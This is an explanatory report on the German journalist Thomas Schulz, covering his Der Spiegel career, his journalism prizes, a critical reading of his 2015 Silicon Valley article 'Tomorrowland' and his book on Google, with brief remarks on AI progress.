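# Thomas Schulz: Der Spiegel's Silicon Valley correspondent and author

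## Who is Thomas Schulz, and how did the career lead to Silicon Valley?

Thomas Schulz (born 1973) is a German journalist and author who has worked for the news magazine Der Spiegel since 2001. In 2008 he began reporting from New York, and in 2012 from San Francisco, where he set up the magazine's Silicon Valley office. He has written books on Google (2015), digital medicine (2018) and living longer (2024).

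Der Spiegel is a weekly news magazine published in Hamburg. It sells roughly 700,000 copies an issue, which makes it one of the largest news magazines in Europe. Its first issue came out in January 1947. The magazine also runs a German news website and has published some of its articles in English since 2004.

Most of what is publicly known about Schulz's career comes from short profiles that speakers' agencies and conference organisers use to advertise him. They agree on the outline, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Thomas Schultz*, from the Swedish agency Talarforum, shares several sentences with the profile from Seoul Speakers, a Korean agency, so both probably copied a text that Schulz or the magazine supplied. Author's notes from his publisher are a little more reliable, since Schulz presumably saw them before they were printed. The prize-giver's own records are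 conclusive for only one of his prizes.

Talarforum also misspells the surname in its heading, which matters because Der Spiegel has had a San Francisco correspondent called Stefan Schultz. Born in 1980, he studied in Hamburg and Lisbon and reported from San Francisco, New York and Beijing, according to the Integral European Conference's *SCHULTZ, Stefan* (2022). Thomas Schulz has also reported from two of those three cities, and both men's biographies list the same business journalism prize, so a byline with only a surname or an initial is not enough to tell them apart.

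### Education

Schulz studied political science at Goethe University Frankfurt and communication at the University of Miami, which he attended on a scholarship from Fulbright, the American government's academic exchange programme. According to Talarforum, he has a master's degree from each university. No biography mentions training in computing, engineering or medicine, the fields he later wrote books about.

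Schulz was later a visiting scholar at Harvard, which usually means a guest who does research for a limited time without taking a degree or joining the faculty. Talarforum gives the research subject as globalisation, while Life Summit, a Berlin conference, gives it as international economic policy in *Thomas Schulz*. The two descriptions could easily refer to the same project.

None of the profiles gives a year for the stay, but those that describe Schulz as living in San Francisco already mention it, so it came before his return. It may have been before he joined Der Spiegel or during a break from the job.

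### New York and the financial crisis

The biographies don't describe Schulz's first seven years at the magazine. The next event they give is his move to New York as a correspondent in 2008. Unlike an editor in Hamburg, who mostly commissions and revises other people's texts, a foreign correspondent lives in the place he covers. He follows events there for the editors at home, builds up contacts, proposes stories, and has to explain the country to readers who may know little about it.

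In New York, Schulz focused on Wall Street, according to the German speakers' agency Redner & Perspektiven in *Thomas Schulz*. Talarforum and Seoul Speakers both mention his extensive reporting on the financial crisis. The subject was almost unavoidable at the time, because the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 and the consequences occupied business journalists for years.

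The best documented article from this period is "Eine Bombenidee", which Schulz wrote with eleven colleagues. In everyday German the title means a terrific idea, but it also contains the word for a bomb. The article is about how the euro, a currency that was supposed to bind Europe together, ended up in crisis. It won a major prize in May 2012, some months before Schulz left New York. As late as 2012, the work for which other journalists honoured Schulz was about currencies and public debt, not Silicon Valley.

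Still, Schulz probably shifted to covering technology more gradually than his move to San Francisco suggests. In *Zukunftsmedizin*, his book on digital medicine, Schulz (2018) writes that he had gathered insights in the headquarters and laboratories of Silicon Valley over almost a decade. The San Francisco office was then less than six years old, so if that figure is exact, he was already visiting technology companies while he lived in New York. He may also have been loosely counting all his years in America.

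### The San Francisco office

Schulz moved to San Francisco in 2012. Talarforum and Seoul Speakers place the move late in the year, and Redner & Perspektiven states that he began work on *Der Spiegel*'s office at the end of 2012. The German author's note in the paperback of his *Zukunftsmedizin* (2019) uses a verb that means building something up, and the English profiles also describe him as building or establishing the office. He therefore had to create the magazine's presence in the region rather than take over an existing desk and its contacts.

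His job titles from these years vary. Seoul Speakers lists him as "Senior U.S. Correspondent", while Talarforum calls him both the magazine's business correspondent in the United States and its business and technology correspondent there. The last title suggests that technology was added to an existing business brief. Der Spiegel probably sent a Wall Street reporter because it wanted someone who could analyse a large company and explain where its money and influence came from, rather than someone to review gadgets or software. Talarforum says he wrote long articles analysing the leading internet and high-tech companies, as well as progress in computer science and biotechnology. He also wrote about the effects of digital technology on politics and culture.

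Such work depends on access to technology companies, which are secretive, and a German weekly has less influence in California than an American newspaper. Redner & Perspektiven nonetheless advertises "exclusive access" to Google, Apple and Facebook. That is sales language, but in the 2018 book Schulz lists the Google founder Larry Page, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the people he had met and talked to. Such access is valuable to a reporter but also awkward, since a company can withdraw it. How far it shaped his judgement has to be assessed from his articles and books.

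Schulz wrote longer works as his posting went on. *Digitale Revolution*, an e-book on the internet economy, came out in 2014, and in 2015 he published the article "Tomorrowland" and the book on Google. By then he was as much an author as a magazine correspondent, and the books presumably led to the speaking engagements that produced those profiles.

### Return to Germany and later posts

No biography gives the date Schulz left San Francisco, but two editions of the same book narrow it down. In the introduction to the 2018 hardback, Schulz looks back on more than five years as the magazine's Silicon Valley correspondent and once calls the region "here". Counting from late 2012, that puts the introduction at the end of 2017 or later. The author's note in the paperback, published on 9 September 2019, puts his American posting in the past tense and gives its length as almost a decade, starting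 in 2008.

Together, these suggest that Schulz left around the end of 2017 or during 2018. A later date, up to the summer of 2019, is possible only if "almost a decade" is imprecise. Redner & Perspektiven still describes Schulz as living in San Francisco on a page that lists the 2018 book. That fits a departure in 2018, but it is weak evidence because agencies often add a new title to a profile without updating the rest.

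It is unclear what Schulz did directly after his return. The more recent profiles give him the same post by the mid-2020s but translate it differently. *Thomas Schulz*, a profile on the longevity website Live Forever Club last updated in February 2025, lists him as a reporter on the magazine's editorial board. Life Summit lists him as "Chief Reporter for the editorial board".

An English-speaking reader may misunderstand both versions, because at an American newspaper the editorial board is the group that writes unsigned opinion pieces. The German term behind the translation is most likely *Chefredaktion*, the small group of chief editors who run the magazine. A reporter attached to them normally works directly for them rather than for a single department such as business or science. That leaves room for long projects that cross departments, like one on the medical ambitions of technology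 companies.

Dirk Kurbjuweit is the editor-in-chief of Der Spiegel. One speakers' agency gives Schulz that title, but the other biographies contradict it. Someone probably saw the word *Chefredaktion* in a German job title and took it for the top job. Since 2024 Schulz has also held an advisory post at a centre for healthy ageing in Toulouse.

### Awards

The biographies credit Schulz with four journalism prizes but almost never give the year, the category or the title of the winning article. The evidence is stronger for some of the prizes than for others.

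Schulz and eleven co-authors won the 2012 Henri Nannen Prize in the category "Dokumentation" for an article in Der Spiegel. The prize's own list of winners, *Liste aller Preisträger 1977-2018*, includes him but omits the article's title. The shortlist from the Henri Nannen Preis (2012) has the same twelve authors under "Eine Bombenidee". Both documents are needed to connect him to that article with confidence, because the shortlist abbreviates first names and also includes an S. Schulz, who was nominated with another Spiegel team for an article about a power cut.

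Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute, described the prize as the most prestigious award for print journalism in Germany and compared it to the Pulitzer Prize. The 2012 ceremony is mainly remembered because three reporters from the Süddeutsche Zeitung turned down the award for investigative reporting rather than share it with the tabloid Bild. Schulz shared his team's prize with eleven others, which is good evidence that his editors wanted him on a major story. We can infer little about his individual writing, since the records do not show who wrote which part.

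Schulz plausibly won the Georg von Holtzbrinck Prize for business journalism, but this is unconfirmed. The 2019 author's note and the profiles by Redner & Perspektiven and Live Forever Club all list the prize without giving a year or naming an article. The Integral European Conference records that Stefan Schultz won a Holtzbrinck Prize, so an agency could have confused the two men. A publisher is less likely to make that mistake in its own author's book, and quite possibly both men won.

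The evidence for the German Journalist Prize is thinner. Live Forever Club and Life Summit both credit Schulz with it, but the 2019 author's note does not mention it. He may have won it later, or the publisher may have left it out for lack of space. The prize is presumably the Deutscher Journalistenpreis, which has honoured German-language articles on business and finance since 2007. The Deutscher Journalistenpreis (2020) explains that jurors receive only the text, without the author's name or the layout, so a writer's fame should not help. In 2020 they chose from 420 articles from 94 publications. The organisers keep every nominated and winning article since 2007 on their website, so finding the year and title of a winning article by Schulz there would settle the question.

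The 2019 author's note and Redner & Perspektiven call the fourth award "Reporter of the Year", while the two later profiles call it "Journalist of the Year". These are probably the same honour. The trade journal medium magazin chooses "Journalists of the Year" in a range of categories, including "Reporter", so someone who came first in that category could fairly use either title. The results that medium magazin (2016) published, for example, list separate winners for politics, business and sport, and both a national and a regional winner in the reporter category.

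Schulz was not among the first-place winners in 2016, when Jaafar Abdul Karim won the national reporter award and Gabriele Fischer of the magazine brand eins won the business award. If he came first, it must have been in another year between 2004, when the award began, and 2019, when the paperback came out. Without the year and category, it is unclear whether "Reporter of the Year" means first place or a lower one, because the journal also ranks runners-up. Bertelsmann (2015), the media group, reported a seventh place in the business category for a reporter at one of its newspapers.

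## What has Schulz reported about Silicon Valley and artificial intelligence?

Schulz's fullest magazine account of Silicon Valley is *Tomorrowland*, a long article published in English on 4 March 2015, a little over two years after he moved to San Francisco. He uses "Silicon Valley" to mean both the region south of the city, where many large technology companies have their headquarters, and the technology industry as a whole. Schulz (2015) argues that a small group of entrepreneurs is changing how everyone lives, and that politicians have to lead the debate about it. To show how the group thinks, he portrays the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun, the investor Peter Thiel and Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of the lodging website Airbnb.

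### The argument of "Tomorrowland"

Schulz begins with the ride-hailing company Uber and its founder, Travis Kalanick, who ran it at the time. He calls Uber a great product, better than a taxi and cheaper in most places. In five years it had spread to more than 260 cities, and it was worth $41 billion, almost as much as Deutsche Bank. But when Portland, Oregon, banned the service in late 2014, Kalanick launched it there anyway, and in Germany Uber ignored court orders.

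Schulz thinks this conflict will spread because technology advances exponentially, by repeated doubling. He compares it to a snowball that sets off an avalanche. The iPhone was only seven years old at the time, and most people had already forgotten life without it. If the pace keeps rising, the changes so far are just the start. He likens the result to the industrialisation of the 19th century, which changed how people thought and lived as well as how they worked, but he expects this transformation to happen much faster.

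Schulz writes that a few hundred people drive the change, mostly founders, chief executives and investors. They believe that technology can make humanity better, a belief he compares to a religion, whereas earlier elites, such as the oil barons and the Wall Street bankers he used to cover, mainly wanted money. The new elite sees regulation as a relic. If a value such as privacy gets in the way of a product, its members would rather develop new values than give up the product.

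Schulz thinks elected politicians haven't decided whether to shape this process or watch it. He wants them to lead the discussion, because otherwise the entrepreneurs will settle political questions through what they build.

### Ray Kurzweil and the singularity

The theory of exponential progress comes from Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google. He predicts that by 2029 computers will be able to do everything humans can, only better. He also popularized the term "singularity" for a future point at which technological change becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life.

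The meaning of "singularity" changes during the article. Schulz first explains it as the moment when humans and machines become very similar. He then quotes Kurzweil's own definition, which is about the speed of change. Thrun later tells him that the singularity has already arrived and is a gradual process. Schulz claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley believes in the idea in some form. This is hard to disprove because the term is so loose that an engineer who merely expects computers to keep improving would count as a believer.

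Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a walk. Thirty one-metre steps cover 30 metres, but one metre doubled 30 times is about a billion metres, or nearly 27 times around the Earth. For computer chips, Schulz relies on Moore's law, the observation that their power doubles roughly every two years, and adds that a processor from 2014 is 32 million times as powerful as Intel's first chip from 1971. The two statements don't quite agree, because doubling every two years for 43 years gives a factor of about 3 million. To reach 32 million, power would have to double in just under 21 months. A small error in the assumed pace thus changes the result tenfold, which is a good reason to distrust exponential forecasts that give a date.

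Schulz says Kurzweil has often, though not always, been right, but gives only examples of correct predictions. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat humans at chess within eight years, and it happened in 1997. He also foresaw self-driving cars and the importance of the internet. Without the failed predictions, a reader can't judge how much weight to give the correct ones.

The 2029 forecast looks far less eccentric now than it did in 2015. AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete about half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But Kurzweil said "everything", which includes AI research as well as physical work such as nursing and plumbing. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported on an attempt to have two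 leading models invent a new way of training AI, and the better one achieved 15% of the gain from a method that humans had recently found. Success in mathematics is also little evidence that AI will soon be able to do physical work. Kurzweil may still be right, or wrong by only a few years.

Schulz also visits Singularity University, which Kurzweil and several partners founded in 2009. Managers and entrepreneurs go there to learn to stop thinking in linear terms, and they are supposed to aim for a company that reaches a billion people within ten years. Despite its name, the school has no undergraduates and its courses are not accredited, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, which also reported that Google and Microsoft gave money and NASA provided the campus. This support is better evidence than an interview that Kurzweil's ideas had powerful backers, although a company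 can fund a school without agreeing with what it teaches.

### Sebastian Thrun on jobs and slow laws

Thrun comes from Solingen in western Germany. He founded Google X, Google's research laboratory, and led the work on its driverless car. Unlike Kurzweil, he doesn't think machines will ever replace people completely, but he expects them to make so many people redundant that societies will have to rethink education, work and government. He tells Schulz that one person in the right system is now as efficient as 100 people were a short time ago. He considers the replacement of jobs by software irreversible.

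Thrun's answer is lifelong learning that everyone can afford. He was then running Udacity, which sells online courses, and hoped it would eventually produce 1,000 graduates a day. Thrun may well be sincere, but he was also selling the remedy for the problem he described, and Schulz doesn't press him on this.

Thrun keeps a list of 20 areas in which he could change people's lives. Road safety came first, because driver error kills 1.2 million people a year. Schulz wrote in 2015 that the driverless car had taken care of that item, which was much too early because the car was still a working prototype. Ten years later Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had covered 100 million miles without a driver, according to Think:Act Magazine's *Sebastian Thrun on the next wave of AI*. That achievement vindicates Thrun's belief that the car could work, but American roads see only slightly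 more than one death per 100 million miles, so the distance is too short to prove that the cars prevent deaths.

Thrun is frank about the law. He says that rules exist to cement existing structures and that people like him try to get around them. He praises Kalanick for moving fast, because the laws Uber was breaking would have stopped a slower company. He also complains that laws are local while technology is global. When Schulz asks whether the entrepreneurs would like to reinvent the state too, Thrun says that of course they would. These remarks are the article's best evidence for the claim that the elite resists regulation, since a prominent member of it defends lawbreaking without prompting from a critic.

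Thrun also describes presenting his vision of the future at a dinner with Joachim Gauck, then the German president. Gauck told him afterwards that he found Thrun frightening. Thrun understood the reaction but wanted Germans to talk more about opportunities. Gauck's reaction fits what the American media scholar Fred Turner had written in Die Zeit (2014) a few months earlier. Turner said it was no surprise if Germans felt threatened, because digital technology was bringing them a new wave of Americanisation.

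### Peter Thiel on libertarianism and monopoly

Thiel co-founded the payment service PayPal and was Facebook's first outside investor, paying $500,000 for about a tenth of the company. Schulz presents him as the chief ideologist of the group. Libertarians want as much individual freedom and as little government as possible, and Thiel says their philosophy is "quite strong" in Silicon Valley. He has acted on that philosophy through his foundation, which gives $100,000 each to 20 people under 20 every year on condition that they leave university for at least two years. He also donated $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build floating communities in international waters.

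Thiel attributes technology's uneven progress to regulation. He argues that computers and software, the world of "bits," have advanced quickly because governments have mostly left them alone, while heavy regulation has slowed medicine and transport, the world of "atoms." He misses the big dreams of the 1950s and 1960s, such as underwater cities and supersonic travel, and finds today's focus on the internet far too narrow.

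Thiel's view contradicts Kurzweil's, and Schulz does not address the contradiction. In Schulz's portrait of Kurzweil, faster computers are setting off rapid advances in medicine, materials and biotechnology. Thiel thinks such fields are stuck. If he is right, the exponential growth at the start of Schulz's argument applies to computing but not to technology in general, and much of the comparison with industrialisation no longer holds.

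Thiel also claims, provocatively, that monopolies are good. He argues that competition destroys profits, whereas a "creative monopoly" earns money with a new product that benefits everybody. He advises founders to find a market they can dominate and hold it for as long as possible. Customers gain when a company invents something, but they don't obviously gain when it then keeps rivals out for decades. Schulz doesn't raise this objection when he reports the argument, though his own worry about a digital monopoly depends on it.

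According to Schulz, Thiel wanted nothing to do with Washington. That was already doubtful, because Thiel had co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company that works for government agencies and that Schulz's portrait doesn't mention. *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness*, published by the IWM, a research institute in Vienna, counts Palantir among the companies that have benefited from massive state subsidies. In 2016 Thiel backed Donald Trump for president, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg publicly defended him for it, as *The Libertarian Logic of Peter Thiel* recounts. Schulz took a libertarian's description of himself too much at face value, since Thiel disliked government when it set limits but was happy to work with it as a customer or an ally.

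The article's photo captions are unreliable for quoting Thiel. One misattributes to him a remark about having wanted to join the revolution, which in the text comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

### Joe Gebbia and Airbnb as a movement

Gebbia is the gentlest of the four, and Schulz compares his company, Airbnb, with Uber. Both businesses let people earn money from their own property, and both violated local rules. Uber fought the city of Portland, while Airbnb started a joint project with it. In San Francisco, Airbnb added lodging tax to its fees, as the tax authorities demanded. Schulz suspects that this friendliness may not last and thinks the company is just as ambitious. Gebbia wants to sell the whole trip worldwide, including excursions, rental cars and food.

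He attributes Airbnb's success to "design thinking", in which a company immediately builds a rough version of a product and improves it by watching people use it. In the first months, Airbnb's founders often stayed overnight with their earliest users and went through the website with them. Schulz contrasts this with ordinary companies, which may spend up to a year on a product nobody needs.

Gebbia sees Airbnb as a movement for a fairer economy more than as a business. Schulz grants that this may be window dressing, like an organic label on a supermarket product, but writes that the only certainty is that Gebbia means it. An interviewer can't be certain of that, least of all with someone who has told the same story many times. Schulz also trusts Gebbia's numbers. Gebbia tells him that Airbnb has 400,000 guests that night and that people book 277 stays a minute. These are almost certainly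 one figure in two forms, since 400,000 divided by the minutes in a day is about 277.

### Do four people speak for an elite?

The portraits work well as portraits, but they are weak evidence about a few hundred people, and Schulz gives no source for that number. He picked prominent and outspoken people, who are the most likely to have a grand theory of the future. He was unlikely to include a chief executive who simply wanted to sell more database software. Two of the four people he chose had worked for Google.

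All four are also men. Schulz points out that Silicon Valley is a masculine world and asks whether a global vision can be so one-sided, so it is odd that he didn't interview a woman. The wider region is more mixed than the elite he describes. According to figures printed with Turner's essay in Die Zeit, it has 2.92 million people, 36% of whom were born abroad, compared with 13% in the United States as a whole.

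All four are confident that technology can improve the world, and they want to affect enormous numbers of people. But Thrun and Thiel openly regard rules as obstacles, while Gebbia negotiates and Kurzweil doesn't discuss them. Thrun's remark that the leading figures all know each other well supports the picture of a close network, though they could still disagree.

A later survey of more than 600 technology entrepreneurs, by the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein, partly supports Schulz. It found that most were sceptical of regulation, as he had reported. But they also tended to favour higher taxes on the rich and more spending on the poor, which libertarians generally oppose, so Schulz was probably wrong that libertarianism was the dominant philosophy.

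Even the hostility to rules looks more complicated in 2026. In *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, an article for the Berlin newspaper taz, Lagozinski (2026) reported that AI companies were making headlines by asking to slow the technology down. The experts in the article doubted that altruism was the reason. A company that asks for a slower pace may still want to set that pace itself, which would fit Schulz's remark that the elite prefers to write its own rules.

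Schulz's political conclusion requires only that a few companies have power over many people and that local authorities can't easily control those companies. The article offers good evidence for both. The conclusion doesn't depend on a shared ideology, because if Uber ignores a court order, the court has a problem whether Kalanick believes in a better world or only in money.

### The Californian ideology

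Schulz traces the beliefs of Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs to the 1960s counterculture. Steve Jobs of Apple lived in a commune for a while, and his co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted to take computers away from the rich. Schulz argues that hippie ideals merged over time with a radical faith in markets. The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named this mixture the "Californian ideology" in a mid-1990s essay.

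Barbrook and Cameron meant their essay as criticism. Schulz claims that Silicon Valley then adopted it as the basis for its worldview, but he names nobody who did so, and none of his four interviewees uses the term. The essay more likely described beliefs that were already common.

Andrian Kreye (2015) of the Süddeutsche Zeitung found it misleading to see Silicon Valley as the heir of San Francisco's counterculture and its socialist leanings. He looked instead to older American ideas, including the individualism of the 19th-century writer Henry David Thoreau and the belief that Americans were destined to expand across the continent. These ideas explain the urge to conquer new markets better than hippie communes do, though the counterculture explains the informal manners and the talk of revolution.

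Schulz treats the Californian ideology as a set of beliefs held by founders. Scholz (2015), in *In the Valley of Lies*, a piece for the German weekly der Freitag, argues that anyone who uses an Apple laptop, searches with Google or books a flat on Airbnb is living by that ideology, whether or not they have heard of it. She considers the beliefs of four famous men much less important, because the products would reorganise daily life even if their makers were cynics.

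Schulz places the entrepreneurs in a libertarian tradition of radical thinkers, in which he mistakenly includes Noam Chomsky alongside Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek. Rand, a novelist, defended unrestrained capitalism as a moral ideal, and Hayek, an economist, argued that market prices carry knowledge that no central planner could collect. Chomsky, a linguist and critic of American power, calls himself a libertarian socialist, using "libertarian" in an older sense for people on the left who oppose both a powerful state and private control of industry. He has described large corporations as private tyrannies.

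The list's only merit is that all three distrust authority. But Schulz uses the tradition to explain the "hardcore capitalism" of Silicon Valley, and Chomsky counts companies like Google among the authorities to distrust, so he would have been more useful to Schulz as a critic of that capitalism.

### What politicians should do

In his conclusion, Schulz contrasts the entrepreneurs' optimism with *The Circle*, a novel by Dave Eggers in which a digital company gradually takes away people's freedom while granting their wishes. He sides with neither, writing that fewer deaths from road accidents and cancer would be real gains, but that people also have a right not to be as efficient as possible. He argues that only clear political guidelines can keep a society from swinging between euphoria and panic.

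Schulz doesn't say what the guidelines should be. He proposes nothing on monopolies, data or drivers' rights, and doesn't suggest which parliament or authority should act. This is a serious gap in his case for political leadership, because he has just explained why politicians would struggle to provide it. The companies operate worldwide and want only to conquer markets, while politicians act locally and want several things at once, including protection from the companies and new jobs at home. He calls the political class overstrained and often reactionary, and expects no strict rules from Barack Obama, then the American president.

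Der Spiegel's presentation may have made the debate more heated. In March 2015 its cover about a "Weltregierung" (world government) showed five technology executives in a menacing line. The cover was probably for "Tomorrowland", which names all five. Kreye counted three Jews, a gay man and a blonde woman among them and asked whether this was supposed to be the new world conspiracy. He hoped the prejudice was unintended. Schulz is fairer in the text, where he stresses that the entrepreneurs state their plans openly. As a correspondent in California, he probably had little say over the cover.

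### Reporting on a single company

On a smaller scale, Schulz wrote about Postmates, a San Francisco delivery company founded by the German-born Bastian Lehmann. The American blog Afflictor reprinted a long extract of the article. Postmates wanted to do for goods what Uber did for rides. Customers ordered almost anything through an app, and a courier fetched it by bike or car. As at Uber, the couriers were independent contractors who could choose their hours but lacked the protections of employees.

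Schulz reports that Postmates had 198 staff, nearly $60 million from investors and 70,000 orders a week in 26 metropolitan areas. He calls its rise meteoric, though the orders averaged fewer than 400 a day in each area. He writes that many in Silicon Valley expected the company to join the likes of Airbnb and Uber. Afflictor recalled that two earlier companies, UrbanFetch and Kozmo, had tried the same business before smartphones existed, and joked that the flexible hours would leave couriers time for a second job with benefits. Uber bought Postmates in 2020.

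### Artificial intelligence as a danger

When "Tomorrowland" came out, people were debating whether AI itself could be dangerous. In *The Next Wave*, an interview from about that time, Markoff mentions that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had all recently called it an existential threat. Schulz leaves this debate out, although Kurzweil's forecast of machines that surpass humans in everything raises the question of who would control them. The dangers Schulz discusses come from people, namely entrepreneurs with too much power and employers who replace workers with software.

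Little of Schulz's magazine reporting on AI from 2016 onwards is easy to find, so his views on it after the release of ChatGPT have to come mainly from his books. His colleague Martin Schlak wrote Der Spiegel's July 2026 article on AI that improves itself. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) describes companies raising hundreds of millions in the hope of building such systems.

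## What does the book on Google say, and how critical is it?

In October 2015, seven months after "Tomorrowland", the Munich publisher DVA published Schulz's book on Google, *Was Google wirklich will* ("What Google Really Wants"). The book covers a single company rather than the whole industry, which the article had portrayed through four entrepreneurs. DVA advertised it as a close-up based on exclusive access to Google, with a look inside its secret laboratories.

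In *Was Google wirklich will*, Schulz argues that Google's leaders sincerely want to change the world. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, they firmly believe that technology can improve the world and are gradually turning the company into a "Zukunftsmaschine" (future machine). Based on one reader's summary on the same site, Schulz starts with Google's origins and the dreams of its co-founder Larry Page, and ends with the company's disputes in Europe and the effects of automation. Redner & Perspektiven adds that he explains how the group is organised and which political and ethical ideas influence its decisions.

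The book's account of Google's organisation must have aged quickly, because Google became part of a new holding company, Alphabet, only ten days before the book went on sale. By February 2017 a Goodreads reader was calling some of the information out of date.

### The founders

Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, when both were doctoral students at Stanford. Their search engine ranked a web page by how many other pages linked to it and how important those pages were. When Schulz was researching the book, Page was chief executive and Brin oversaw the more speculative projects. Time described Page as unusually ambitious and impatient, and reported that he had set up a group of top managers known as the "L Team", with L for Larry.

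In an interview with the German broadcaster DW, *Google co-founders' personal take on biotech* (2015), Schulz said the founders want Google to be the most important and successful company for the next 50 or 100 years and think they can affect society as a whole. He insisted that this was "not a PR thing", but added that they want to change the world "according to what Larry Page thinks is important".

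That last remark is Schulz's sharpest criticism of Google in the interview. Page and Brin held shares that carried ten votes each, which together gave them a majority, so the other shareholders couldn't overrule them. Users had no vote. Both men gave up their management posts in 2019 but kept their voting power.

### The 10x rule

Google's rule for choosing projects was "10x", meaning that a new product should be ten times better than what exists. In its introduction to an interview with Page, *Wired* (2013) explained his view that a company that improves a product by 10% is doing much the same as everybody else, and that it probably won't fail badly but certainly won't succeed wildly.

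Simple arithmetic favors the rule if two assumptions hold. If a product is worth 100, a 10% improvement adds 10 and a tenfold improvement adds 900, so the ambitious project has to work only once in 90 attempts to match a safe one that always works. The first assumption is that every attempt costs the same, but a driverless car costs far more to develop than a better road map. The second is that someone can tell a project with a 2% chance of success from one with no chance.

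Only a very rich company can afford so many failures. Time reported that most of Google's $50 billion in revenue still came from search-related advertising. Page could experiment in the laboratories because this original business carried little risk.

Schulz told DW that Google had a second rule, which was that every project had to be for at least a billion people. Its researchers could more or less do what they wanted, but the company wouldn't pick an illness that affected only a few hundred thousand. Google seems to have applied the rule loosely. One of the devices Schulz described in the same interview was a contact lens that measures blood sugar for people with diabetes, and only about 415 million adults had diabetes in 2015.

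### Internet balloons as an example

Project Loon, Google's attempt to supply internet access from balloons, shows how the two rules worked together. When Google announced it in 2013, roughly two thirds of the world's people were not online. The obvious remedy was to build more mobile phone masts, and a cautious company would have tried to make each one a little cheaper. That hardly helps in a thinly populated region, where a mast reaches too few customers to pay for itself even at a 10% discount.

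Under the 10x rule, the engineers had to find an alternative to the mast rather than improve it. They put the radio equipment on a balloon about 20 kilometres up, twice as high as an airliner flies, where it could serve an area some 80 kilometres across. The balloon had no engine, so it rose or sank until it reached a wind blowing in a useful direction. When it drifted away, another had to replace it. The project also passed the billion-person test easily. Its chief technical architect, Richard DeVaul, said that his team was allowed to try things that really might not work.

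Loon's balloons flew well, but the project failed as a business. It began a commercial service in Kenya in 2020, and Alphabet closed it in 2021 because costs had not fallen far enough.

Loon's fate also points to a weakness in the rule. Engineers compare their idea with what exists when they start, but the competition keeps improving. If ordinary masts get 10% better every year, they are 2.6 times as good after ten years, and a tenfold advantage has shrunk to less than fourfold. Mobile networks spread widely during Loon's lifetime, and the people still without coverage were the hardest to reach and the least able to pay.

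### The other projects

Loon belonged to Google X, the laboratory that Sebastian Thrun founded. Astro Teller headed the laboratory in 2014 with the official title "Captain of Moonshots", according to Fortune (2014). Google uses "moonshot" for a project that will probably fail but would matter enormously if it succeeded. The laboratory was also developing the self-driving car and Glass, a small computer worn like spectacles.

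Its strangest machine was a flying wind turbine from Makani, a company Google had bought. Makani mounted turbines on a wing about 8.5 metres long, which flew in circles some 400 metres above the ground and sent electricity down a cable. Winds are stronger and steadier at that height, and a cable needs much less material than a tower. The drawback is that a flying turbine has to land safely in bad weather, when a conventional one can stand still.

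Other projects had their own teams outside X. Calico, a separate company, studies the biology of ageing. Google's quantum computing group was trying to build machines that use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Google also bought a series of robotics companies in 2013, including Boston Dynamics, famous for its walking machines.

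The self-driving cars, the quantum computers, Calico and X still exist in 2026, but Loon and Makani have shut down. Google sold Boston Dynamics in 2017 but still does research on robots.

This is a respectable record for projects that were supposed to fail most of the time, but a much less impressive guide to how Google would change the world in the ten years after the book. Only the cars have become a product that ordinary people pay to use, and only in some cities. The publisher also promised in its description of the book that Google's software would soon control cars, household appliances and Google's own robots. The first two came true to a fair extent. Some carmakers now build Google's software into the dashboard, though it doesn't drive the car, and many homes have a speaker or thermostat that runs on Google's software.

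### Artificial intelligence

According to a reader's summary on Goodreads, the later part of the book deals partly with whether automation through AI and robots will benefit humanity, and Google is optimistic that it will. A Korean reader felt more curiosity than fear about an AI-dominated future after reading it. Both comments suggest that Schulz reported Google's optimism persuasively, but they don't show whether he shared it.

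Neither the publisher's description nor the readers' reviews mention DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, Germany's national digital library, lists search engines, innovation management and high technology among the subjects of the 2017 paperback, but not AI. This is only weak evidence that Schulz gave DeepMind little space, because the company was not yet a selling point when the book appeared. It became widely known five months later, in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

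Whether automation is good for humanity is also a separate question from how much power AI could give Google. Automation could make everyone richer even if one company controlled the machines. Schulz's remark about Page's priorities applies directly to the question of power, because if a few people choose what the laboratories work on, better AI gives their choices more effect. But he made the remark about Google's strategy as a whole, so it would be wrong to quote it as a warning about AI.

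### Sales and translations

The book was evidently a success, but its exact rank is uncertain. Redner & Perspektiven calls it a bestseller, Seoul Speakers claims it reached number one in Germany, and Life Summit calls both this book and the later one on medicine "international bestsellers". All three were advertising Schulz as a speaker, and none names a list or a week. "Number one" could refer to the general non-fiction list, which Der Spiegel publishes, or to a narrower ranking such as business books.

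Seoul Speakers also says the book was sold to several foreign markets, but selling the rights abroad doesn't make it an international bestseller. At least one translation appeared, because the Korean reader on Goodreads complained that it was hard to follow and used Google's translation software to get through it. DW noted in November 2015 that the book was available only in German, and no English edition seems to have followed.

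### What readers thought

The book's average rating on Goodreads is about 4.1, from 251 readers. Of these, 78% gave it four or five stars and nobody gave it one star. People who choose to read 330 pages about Google are probably more interested in the company than most, so the average is weak evidence of how fair Schulz was.

Several reader reviews discuss how critical the book is of Google. Ying Ying, who read it in 2020, found it exciting and well researched but regretted that Schulz let his affection for the company show at the end. Jacques Lafon expected some people to call it an advertisement for Google, but he defended it as careful research that helps to reduce what he considered a hysterical and hypocritical dislike of the company. Another reader, Peter, joked that archaeologists would dig the book up in 2,000 years and take it for religious scripture, and called it excellent.

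The critic and the two admirers reach different verdicts, but all three praise the knowledge in the book and noticed that it could strike people as devoted to Google. "Interesting but somewhat uncritical" is a fair summary of the complaint, which is about tone. None of the three accuses Schulz of getting a fact wrong or hiding one.

### Access, data and monopoly

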